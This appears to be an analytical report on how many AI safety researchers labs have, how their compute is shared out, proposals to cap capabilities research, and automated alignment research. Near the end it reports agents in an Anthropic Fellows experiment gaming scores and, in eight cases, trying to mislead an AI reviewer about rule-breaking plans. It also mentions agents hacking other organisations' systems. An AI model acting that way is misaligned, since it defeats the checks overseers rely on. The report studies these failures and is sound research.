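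Safety's share of researchers may also differ from its 6% share of compute. Training a new model takes far more compute than asking an existing one a few thousand questions. If the average capabilities researcher used three times as much compute as the average safety researcher, 6% of the compute would correspond to about 16% of the researchers. The share could also be below 6%, because some safety researchers work on training methods that need large experiments.

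There seems to be no public figure for how many of Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees do safety research. The field analysis's figure of 40 is now almost certainly too low, because the fellowship alone had probably supplied more than that by autumn 2026. Dividing safety researchers by all employees would also be misleading, since many employees work in areas such as sales, law and recruitment. A lab with 5,000 employees, 2,000 of them in research and 250 of those in safety, could give its safety share as 5% of employees or 12.5% of researchers.

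Nolan notes that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Safety researchers are therefore almost certainly a smaller share of the company than in its first year, even if there are many more of them. The smaller share is weak evidence of whether Anthropic now has enough safety researchers.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check figures like these. Its methods are public, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind could report the same measurement. Without outside checks and shared definitions, a reader could not tell whether a lab that reported 10% did more safety research than Anthropic or only defined safety research more broadly.

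### Drawing the line around capabilities research

In November 2026, several researchers proposed rules for deciding what counts as capabilities work. They wanted to slow AI progress by limiting the compute companies use for such work, but their rules would also determine how much safety research a lab could claim to do.

*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three requirements for a definition. First, cutting the compute for activities classified as capabilities should substantially slow progress. Second, this should hold even if companies rename or rearrange their work to get around the rules. Third, experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

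Calling everything an AI company does "capabilities" would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield preferred a narrower definition because it would let companies spend the rest of their compute on safety and on serving outside users, which spreads knowledge of what the models can do. But when in doubt they would count an activity as capabilities, because they thought missing work that speeds up AI was much worse than including some that doesn't.

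Dean and Larsen (2026) make a similar distinction in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They count compute as capabilities compute if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. By this test, RLHF would be capabilities research, although Anthropic classified it in 2023 as a kind of alignment work.

Counting dual-use research as safety work can more than double a lab's measured safety share. If a lab used 6% of its research compute on work that only improved safety, 10% on dual-use research and 84% on pure capabilities, its safety share would be 6% under Dean and Larsen's definition and 16% if dual-use work counted. The definition can also change whether the share appears to rise or fall. If dual-use research then tripled to 30% while purely safety-related work fell to 4%, the safety share would fall by a third under Dean and Larsen's definition but more than double,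 to 34%, if dual-use work counted.

Dean and Larsen's example of a company's public report shows how much the total matters too. Their imaginary company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 4% for other research and 4% for classifiers that check for misuse. The rest serves customers or stands idle. Non-capabilities research is 4% of all compute, but it is

4 ÷ (64 + 4) ≈ 6%

of research compute, the same as Anthropic's figure for July. If one also counted the classifiers as safety, the company could say that 8% of its compute went to safety. All three descriptions would be accurate.

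Erring toward overcounting capabilities makes sense when the aim is to limit them. But a safety share calculated this way is a minimum, and policymakers who compared it with a target based on a broader definition of safety would think a lab was doing worse than it was.

The proposals are also less suitable for counting people. Westover and Sheffield are not very concerned about how their definition classifies work that needs little compute, because such work barely affects total compute. But a theorist who works out on paper whether an alignment method could succeed might use almost no compute and is still one full member of the safety workforce. A field could hire 100 such people with almost no change in its compute use.

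#### Checking the figures

A company that has to meet a target will be tempted to call more of its work safety. Dean and Larsen want an outside auditor to verify each report. They would also have the company publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10% of the compute labelled "non-capabilities" really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one such project would appear in the sample is

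1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The public would therefore almost certainly see an example, though somebody would still have to recognise it from the description.

Auditors also need to know about all of a company's compute. Lifland (2026) argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around nearly any limit by doing the forbidden work on machines the auditors didn't know about. Hiding capabilities research this way would also inflate the share of compute that appears to go to safety. A company that used 6% of its research compute for safety would appear to use 11% if it hid half of its capabilities research.

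Dean and Larsen think extra measures could keep the error in these reports to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to tell whether capabilities research took 64% of a company's compute or 20%. But if they mean six percentage points, it would be too imprecise to measure a safety share of 4% or 6%, because the error could be as large as the share.

### Proposals for a minimum share

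In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on large AI companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Barnes gave no figure in her interview, but said that a truly rational society would spend a larger share of its AI investment on governance, safety testing and research on risks.

If a minimum share of a lab's research spending were reserved for safety, safety spending could not grow more slowly than the rest of its research for long. OpenAI's 20% promise, by contrast, did not grow with the company's later purchases of compute. If every lab had to follow the same rule, a lab that spent more on safety would not be at a disadvantage to one that spent less.

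Giving safety a third of research compute would be a very large change for a lab that started near Anthropic's 6%. If the lab kept its total research compute the same, it would have to give safety 5.6 times as much as before and cut everything else by 29%. If it cut nothing else, safety compute would have to grow almost eightfold.

A lab could reassign compute in a day, but finding enough safety researchers would take much longer. A lab with 2,000 researchers would need 667 in safety to reach a third, which is more than the entire field had in the 2025 count. Several labs trying this at once would mostly hire from each other and from nonprofits. Pay would rise, as Goolsbee found it did when governments increased research funding, and higher salaries would count towards the target without adding researchers. A lab might also meet the target by transferring engineers who had no interest in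 safety. A minimum that rose by a few percentage points a year would give training programmes time to respond.

Another objection is that nobody knows whether a third is the right share. It could be far too little if alignment turns out to be very hard, or wasteful if the best projects need only a small team. There isn't enough good evidence about alignment's difficulty to settle the question, so any number is partly a judgement about how much caution is reasonable.

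A minimum share for safety also doesn't limit capabilities research. A lab that spent $9 billion on research, a third of it on safety, would spend $6 billion on everything else. If it tripled its budget and kept the same share, it would spend $9 billion on safety and $18 billion on everything else. Its safety researchers would have three times as much money, but much less time to use it if the lab's models improved faster.

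#### Capping capabilities research instead

Dean and Larsen's proposal would limit capabilities research directly. In a blog version published on 18 November 2026, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that capping this research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems improve AI very quickly) by a year. They thought a year was most likely not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and wanted governments to use it to agree on something more lasting.

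Their example shows how such a cap could affect the safety share. Capabilities research falls from 64% of the company's compute to 19%, while non-capabilities research, which includes safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Non-capabilities research then makes up 37% of research compute (11 of 30 percentage points), which is above the one-third target. This share rises mainly because capabilities research shrinks, since the compute for non-capabilities research less than triples. Most of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to serving customers, which rises from 19% to 51% of the company's compute.

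This would probably suit a company better than a minimum safety share, since customers pay for the compute they use. It would also put less strain on the supply of safety researchers. But the people who had worked on capabilities would need other work, and some might move into safety. They could be a large source of experienced recruits, though they would still need supervision in a new subject.

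Other proposals would not change the safety share. One is a deployment lag, which would limit a company's AI research to using models at least, say, six months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judged compute caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and thought combining the two would be best if politically feasible. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic preferred blocking internal use of new models. If a lag slowed progress, safety researchers would have more time before each more capable model arrived, even if a lab hired no more of them.

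### What makes labs hire more safety researchers

Revenue is the simplest reason for a lab to hire more people of every kind. Some safety work also increases revenue, because customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or leaks their data. But this incentive mostly favours research that improves current products, as the history of Superalignment suggests. A lab with more money may also prefer buying chips to hiring, because chips become useful much sooner than new graduates do.

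Incidents can change a lab's priorities quickly. After a series of AI agents hacked other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause some training. Fortune (2026) wrote that the two companies, both preparing to go public, now seemed to be competing to show which took safety more seriously. This competition could create more safety jobs, especially in security and in monitoring agents, or it could produce little more than announcements. The labs could show which happened by publishing the number of safety staff they had before and after the incidents, without revealing anything dangerous.

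Regulation could have a longer-lasting effect, depending on what it requires. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several American states now make labs publish descriptions of their safety practices. Anthropic supported those laws but thinks transparency is no longer enough. A few lawyers and the researchers a lab already has can satisfy a law that requires only a description.

Stricter rules would create more research jobs. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* predicts that governments will first require labs to isolate the models they test and will later ask for evidence that a model won't cause havoc if the lab uses it internally. If producing that evidence took six people three months for each new model, a lab that released eight models a year would need twelve people for this work. The number would rise with the number of models, which is closer to the link between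 safety staff and capabilities investment that a minimum share is meant to create. But these people might otherwise have worked on alignment, in which case the lab would do more testing but less research.

Competition can also work against safety hiring. Fortune added that neither company wanted to slow its models so much that customers left for a more capable rival. A lab in this position may be glad to hire safety researchers as long as their work doesn't delay a release, but it will be less willing to give them a large share of its compute. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers in general can't find out which of their ideas work without compute. A safety team with a small, fixed allocation of compute will eventually have little reason to hire.

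A shortage of suitable people can also limit hiring. METR offers salaries of up to $503,000, and Barnes said it could raise enough money to become many times larger but could not find enough suitable people. She described talent as the main limit on AI safety research. Thousands of people finish safety fellowships, but METR can still struggle to hire, probably because few of them are ready to work without close supervision.

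If Barnes is right, a sudden increase in safety budgets would enlarge the workforce only slightly at first. The workforce would grow more over several years, as long as labs and funders expected the money to continue and some experienced researchers spent their time teaching.

### Whether there are enough researchers

No one can say how many safety researchers would be enough without knowing how hard the problem is, but some people at the labs have said that safety is behind. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic had earlier said, according to The Decoder, that it would be good to have the option to slow or pause frontier development, partly to let alignment research keep up. The company was very unsure whether anyone could solve alignment if AI systems began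 to improve themselves at a rate limited only by compute.

Anthropic asked for a slowdown even though it could hire more safety researchers whatever other companies did. One possible explanation is that it can't find them fast enough. Another is that some safety research takes time however many people do it. If a project needs twelve experiments that each take a month, and each depends on the result of the one before, the project takes a year. More researchers could start other projects, but they could not finish this one much sooner.

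Amodei made his appeal while models were improving faster, which also changes how many researchers the field needs. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Suppose 600 safety researchers had expected to have four years before models reached some dangerous level of ability. They would have done 2,400 researcher-years of work by then. If progress doubles in speed, they have two years and do only 1,200. The field would need to double immediately to make up the difference, but at 26% growth a year doubling would take three years, and models would already have reached that level.

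The calculation assumes that a safety researcher produces as much in a year as before. METR's researchers thought much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI itself. If AI also doubled the speed of safety research, 600 people could do in two years what would once have taken them four.

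## Compute, automated research and the value of another researcher

The number of researchers is an incomplete measure of how much safety research a lab can do. A safety team that hires more people without getting more compute gains less research than the increase in headcount suggests, and AI agents now do some of the work that labs used to hire people for.

### Labour and compute

Research teams make progress by having ideas and testing them. Tadepalli represents this with a model that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

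progress = k × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here k is a constant, and labour includes work by both people and AI. If a team doubles its staff with the same compute, its progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If it doubles both staff and compute, its progress doubles. To double its progress through hiring alone, it would need about 3.5 times as many people.

The model is about software progress in AI, and applying it to alignment research assumes that both work the same way. A theorist needs almost no compute, so twice as many theorists might produce nearly twice as much theory. A team that retrains large models to test safety methods may depend on compute even more than the model implies.

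If the model is roughly right for alignment, safety teams have a lot to gain from a lab's growing supply of compute. One estimate is that the whole safety workforce grows by 26% a year. With fixed compute, staff growth at that rate would raise progress by only 14% a year. If a team hired nobody and its compute tripled every year, as OpenAI's total did from 2023 to 2025, its progress would rise by 64% a year. With both kinds of growth, it would rise by 86%.

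### The automated alignment researcher

OpenAI proposed automating alignment research in August 2022, in *Our approach to alignment research*. It planned to train models to do the research while people reviewed it, and argued that reviewing such work is much easier than producing it. In 2023, the main goal of its Superalignment team was to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a human one, so that the company could run many copies at once. Since OpenAI dissolved that team, Anthropic has published experiments in automating alignment research.

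In April 2026 Anthropic tested the idea on the question of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, which Superalignment had also studied. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 if the strong model does as well as it would after training on correct answers. For example, if the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could get 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

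Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and scored 0.23. Anthropic then had nine agents based on its Claude models work on it in parallel for another five days. The agents designed and ran their own experiments, shared their findings and scored 0.97. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents had the advantage of working far more hours. Two people working full-time for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

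*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published in August 2026, describes a broader experiment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did the work during the Anthropic Fellows Program, which trains human researchers. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, and trying each one on a small model for about 30 minutes.

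For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the people.

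The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues treat it that way. The people could not see how an idea scored and then improve it. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150, so it probably benefited from some luck. A better test would give experienced researchers several days to revise their methods after seeing the scores.

The agents' fixes may also have made the model worse at following instructions. With the best method, the model's instruction-following score in the test sample fell on all ten failures, and on five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was small enough to be chance, but the test could have missed a real loss of around 10 points. The fact that the score fell on all ten suggests that at least some of the loss was real.

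Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to OpenAI's original plan, in which a model helps align a more capable successor. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had received only some of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best set raised Opus's alignment score to 65%. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

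### How much faster research is going

The same kinds of agents also speed up capabilities research. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the pace of work on well-defined tasks roughly doubled, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of this acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

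The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Tadepalli accepts that research has accelerated but attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but Tadepalli is referring to the compute researchers use to test ideas. If AI helps them produce more ideas, the lab has a good reason to buy more compute for experiments. In the labour-and-compute model, AI would have to multiply labour by 3.5 to double progress without more compute. If compute grew along with labour, each would only have to double, and compute would account for 45%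 of the gain.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate of AI's effect on their work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thought the real figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI helped as much as quadrupling every employee's working hours would.

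If Tadepalli is right about the cause, giving a safety team the best agents will speed up its research much less unless the team also gets more compute for experiments.

OpenAI's recent results cover AI research in general, including capabilities research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, measured by how long a person would take, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate on all their work could be lower.

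The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is as much as the salary and other costs assumed earlier for a senior mentor, though OpenAI's real cost is presumably lower. Even so, a safety researcher hired without a budget for agents may produce much less research than one who has a budget.

### Whether safety research speeds up as much

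One reason to automate alignment research, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), is to keep pace with capabilities. Whether automation can do this depends on how much of the work produces results that an agent can check.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects agents to take over alignment experiments at about the same time as capabilities experiments, because both need nearly the same skills. An agent that can find a training method to raise a programming score can probably find one to raise an honesty score. Conceptual research, such as working out what an aligned system would do and how to measure it, is harder to automate because nobody has a reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work and thinks it is often the hardest part of today's alignment experiments.

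Capabilities researchers face this problem too, but less often, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. A model that gives honest answers in a test may be honest, or it may have recognised the test. If people choose a poor measure of honesty, faster agents will sooner find a way to improve the score without making the model more honest. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the best methods in simulated conversations and on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

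Experiments on some alignment failures also take longer. The agents in the August experiment could test so many methods because each required half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days to test 150 methods. Agents might therefore improve alignment more slowly than capabilities, even if they were equally good at both kinds of research.

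Suppose AI triples the speed of work with checkable results and does nothing for the rest. Capabilities research then goes twice as fast if three-quarters of it is checkable, while safety research goes only 1.5 times as fast if half of it is. The 600 safety researchers in the earlier example, who had two years left instead of four, would do the equivalent of 1,800 researcher-years of work instead of 2,400. The field would need 800 researchers immediately to make up the difference.

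Nobody has measured these shares. A lab could estimate its own by having safety and capabilities researchers record how long similar projects took before and after they started using agents, and how much of that time they spent waiting for experiments or checking results.

### Fewer recruits or more senior ones

If agents can do much of the research, labs may have less reason to train people. New employees at Anthropic usually begin with tasks that someone else has specified, which is the work Claude does best, and only later decide what is worth doing. In the August experiment, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150.

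Chen and colleagues also found some evidence that agents did not need direction from people. They started 30 runs from an idea by one of the human researchers and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. However, people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks, which is a large part of the direction a senior researcher gives.

Anthropic's stated reason for the residency for senior people is the opposite view, that judgement about what to study matters more as models improve. Somebody also has to decide which of the agents' results to trust. A researcher who spent 20 minutes on each of 150 proposed methods would need 50 hours to read them all, longer than the agents had to produce them.

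Trust is a practical problem because agents sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. The agents mostly reran the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But the reviewers were AI models too, and could have missed more skilful attempts.

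The disagreement is partly about whether agents work instead of people or need people to direct them. Suppose a team has 20 researchers, and its agents do as much work as another 180 people. If the agents work independently, two new recruits raise the total labour from 200 to 202, which adds about 0.5% to the team's progress in the labour-and-compute model. But if the agents can do nothing useful without direction, and each person can direct nine of them, the two recruits and the 18 extra agents they direct add 10% to the team's labour and about 5% to its progress.

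For problems with good benchmarks, the August experiment suggests the lower figure is more accurate. People still seem better than models at choosing problems. In a 2026 test called TASTE, Anthropic asked models to predict which safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, only slightly better than chance, while researchers agree with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The researchers' preferences could be wrong, but there is no better standard yet.

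This advantage may not last. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done next. In November 2025, its best model suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 51% of cases, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. This shows that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than researchers overall, because the test used only moments when the person had chosen badly and another Claude model judged the answers. The work of Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning fellows could lead to further improvement.

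Labs might need fewer beginners and more experienced researchers for some years, but experienced researchers have to start as beginners. People have usually developed research taste by running experiments and seeing which ones fail, and they may get less practice if agents take over that work. However, a fellow with ten agents can see the results of many more choices in four months than a fellow without them. The fellowships might therefore remain useful if mentors spend less time on coding and more on asking fellows which results they believe and why.

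### Where the compute for safety should come from

To give its safety researchers more compute, a lab must either buy more or take it from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that can take it from customers or from capabilities research.

At first the lab uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. AI takes 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. There is a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it during that time. Gan took this figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not present it as an estimate. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger.

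A regulator tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no stage of AI progress can arrive more than 12 months late.

Taking compute from capabilities research slows AI progress, while taking it from customers doesn't change the pace. Slower progress gives the lab more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability, but the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that capabilities research will free up when it is finished.

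Gan's main result is that the better source depends on how much of that compute customers could use. If their share would rise above 63.5% of the total, finishing early is valuable to them, and it is better to take the extra safety compute from them now. If it would stay below 63.5%, capabilities research should contribute too. In the example, customers' share would rise to 95% if they could use all the compute that became available and stay at 45% if they could use none.

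If the compute comes from customers and the lab uses more of it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Capabilities research becomes the better source if it begins with more than about 64% of the compute. Gan notes that, according to one frontier lab's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If nearly all of that went to capabilities research, capabilities research would be the better source regardless of how much compute customers could use.

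The model does not include researchers. In it, half of safety learning continues without dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. The 11.5% limit would let customers pay for a constant safety share of about 15%, nearly three times the original, which would raise the rate of learning by 36%. The labour-and-compute model gives a 63% increase with the same staff. Neither figure comes from measurements of safety research, and a team short of people might gain less than either. Google DeepMind's safety team, for example, said in 2025 that more people would help it much more than more compute would.

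### Delaying a training run

A lab can also give its safety staff more time by training its next model later. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

If the delay made dangerous capabilities arrive six weeks later, 100 safety researchers would together gain 600 weeks of work, about as much as eleven or twelve extra people would do in a year. Anthropic would not have to find or train anyone.

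The actual gain is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. At two and a half days, 100 researchers would gain a combined 250 days, or about eight months of one person's time. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, so it may have better methods when pretraining begins and recover some of the lost time.

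The six weeks are worth more for tasks that staff must finish before this particular model exists, such as securing the computers that will store it or removing harmful material from its training data. Staff can do these tasks properly even if the delay barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If safety researchers can use the model during those two weeks, they will have better agents than their colleagues in capabilities. With four such models a year, they would have that advantage for 56 days.
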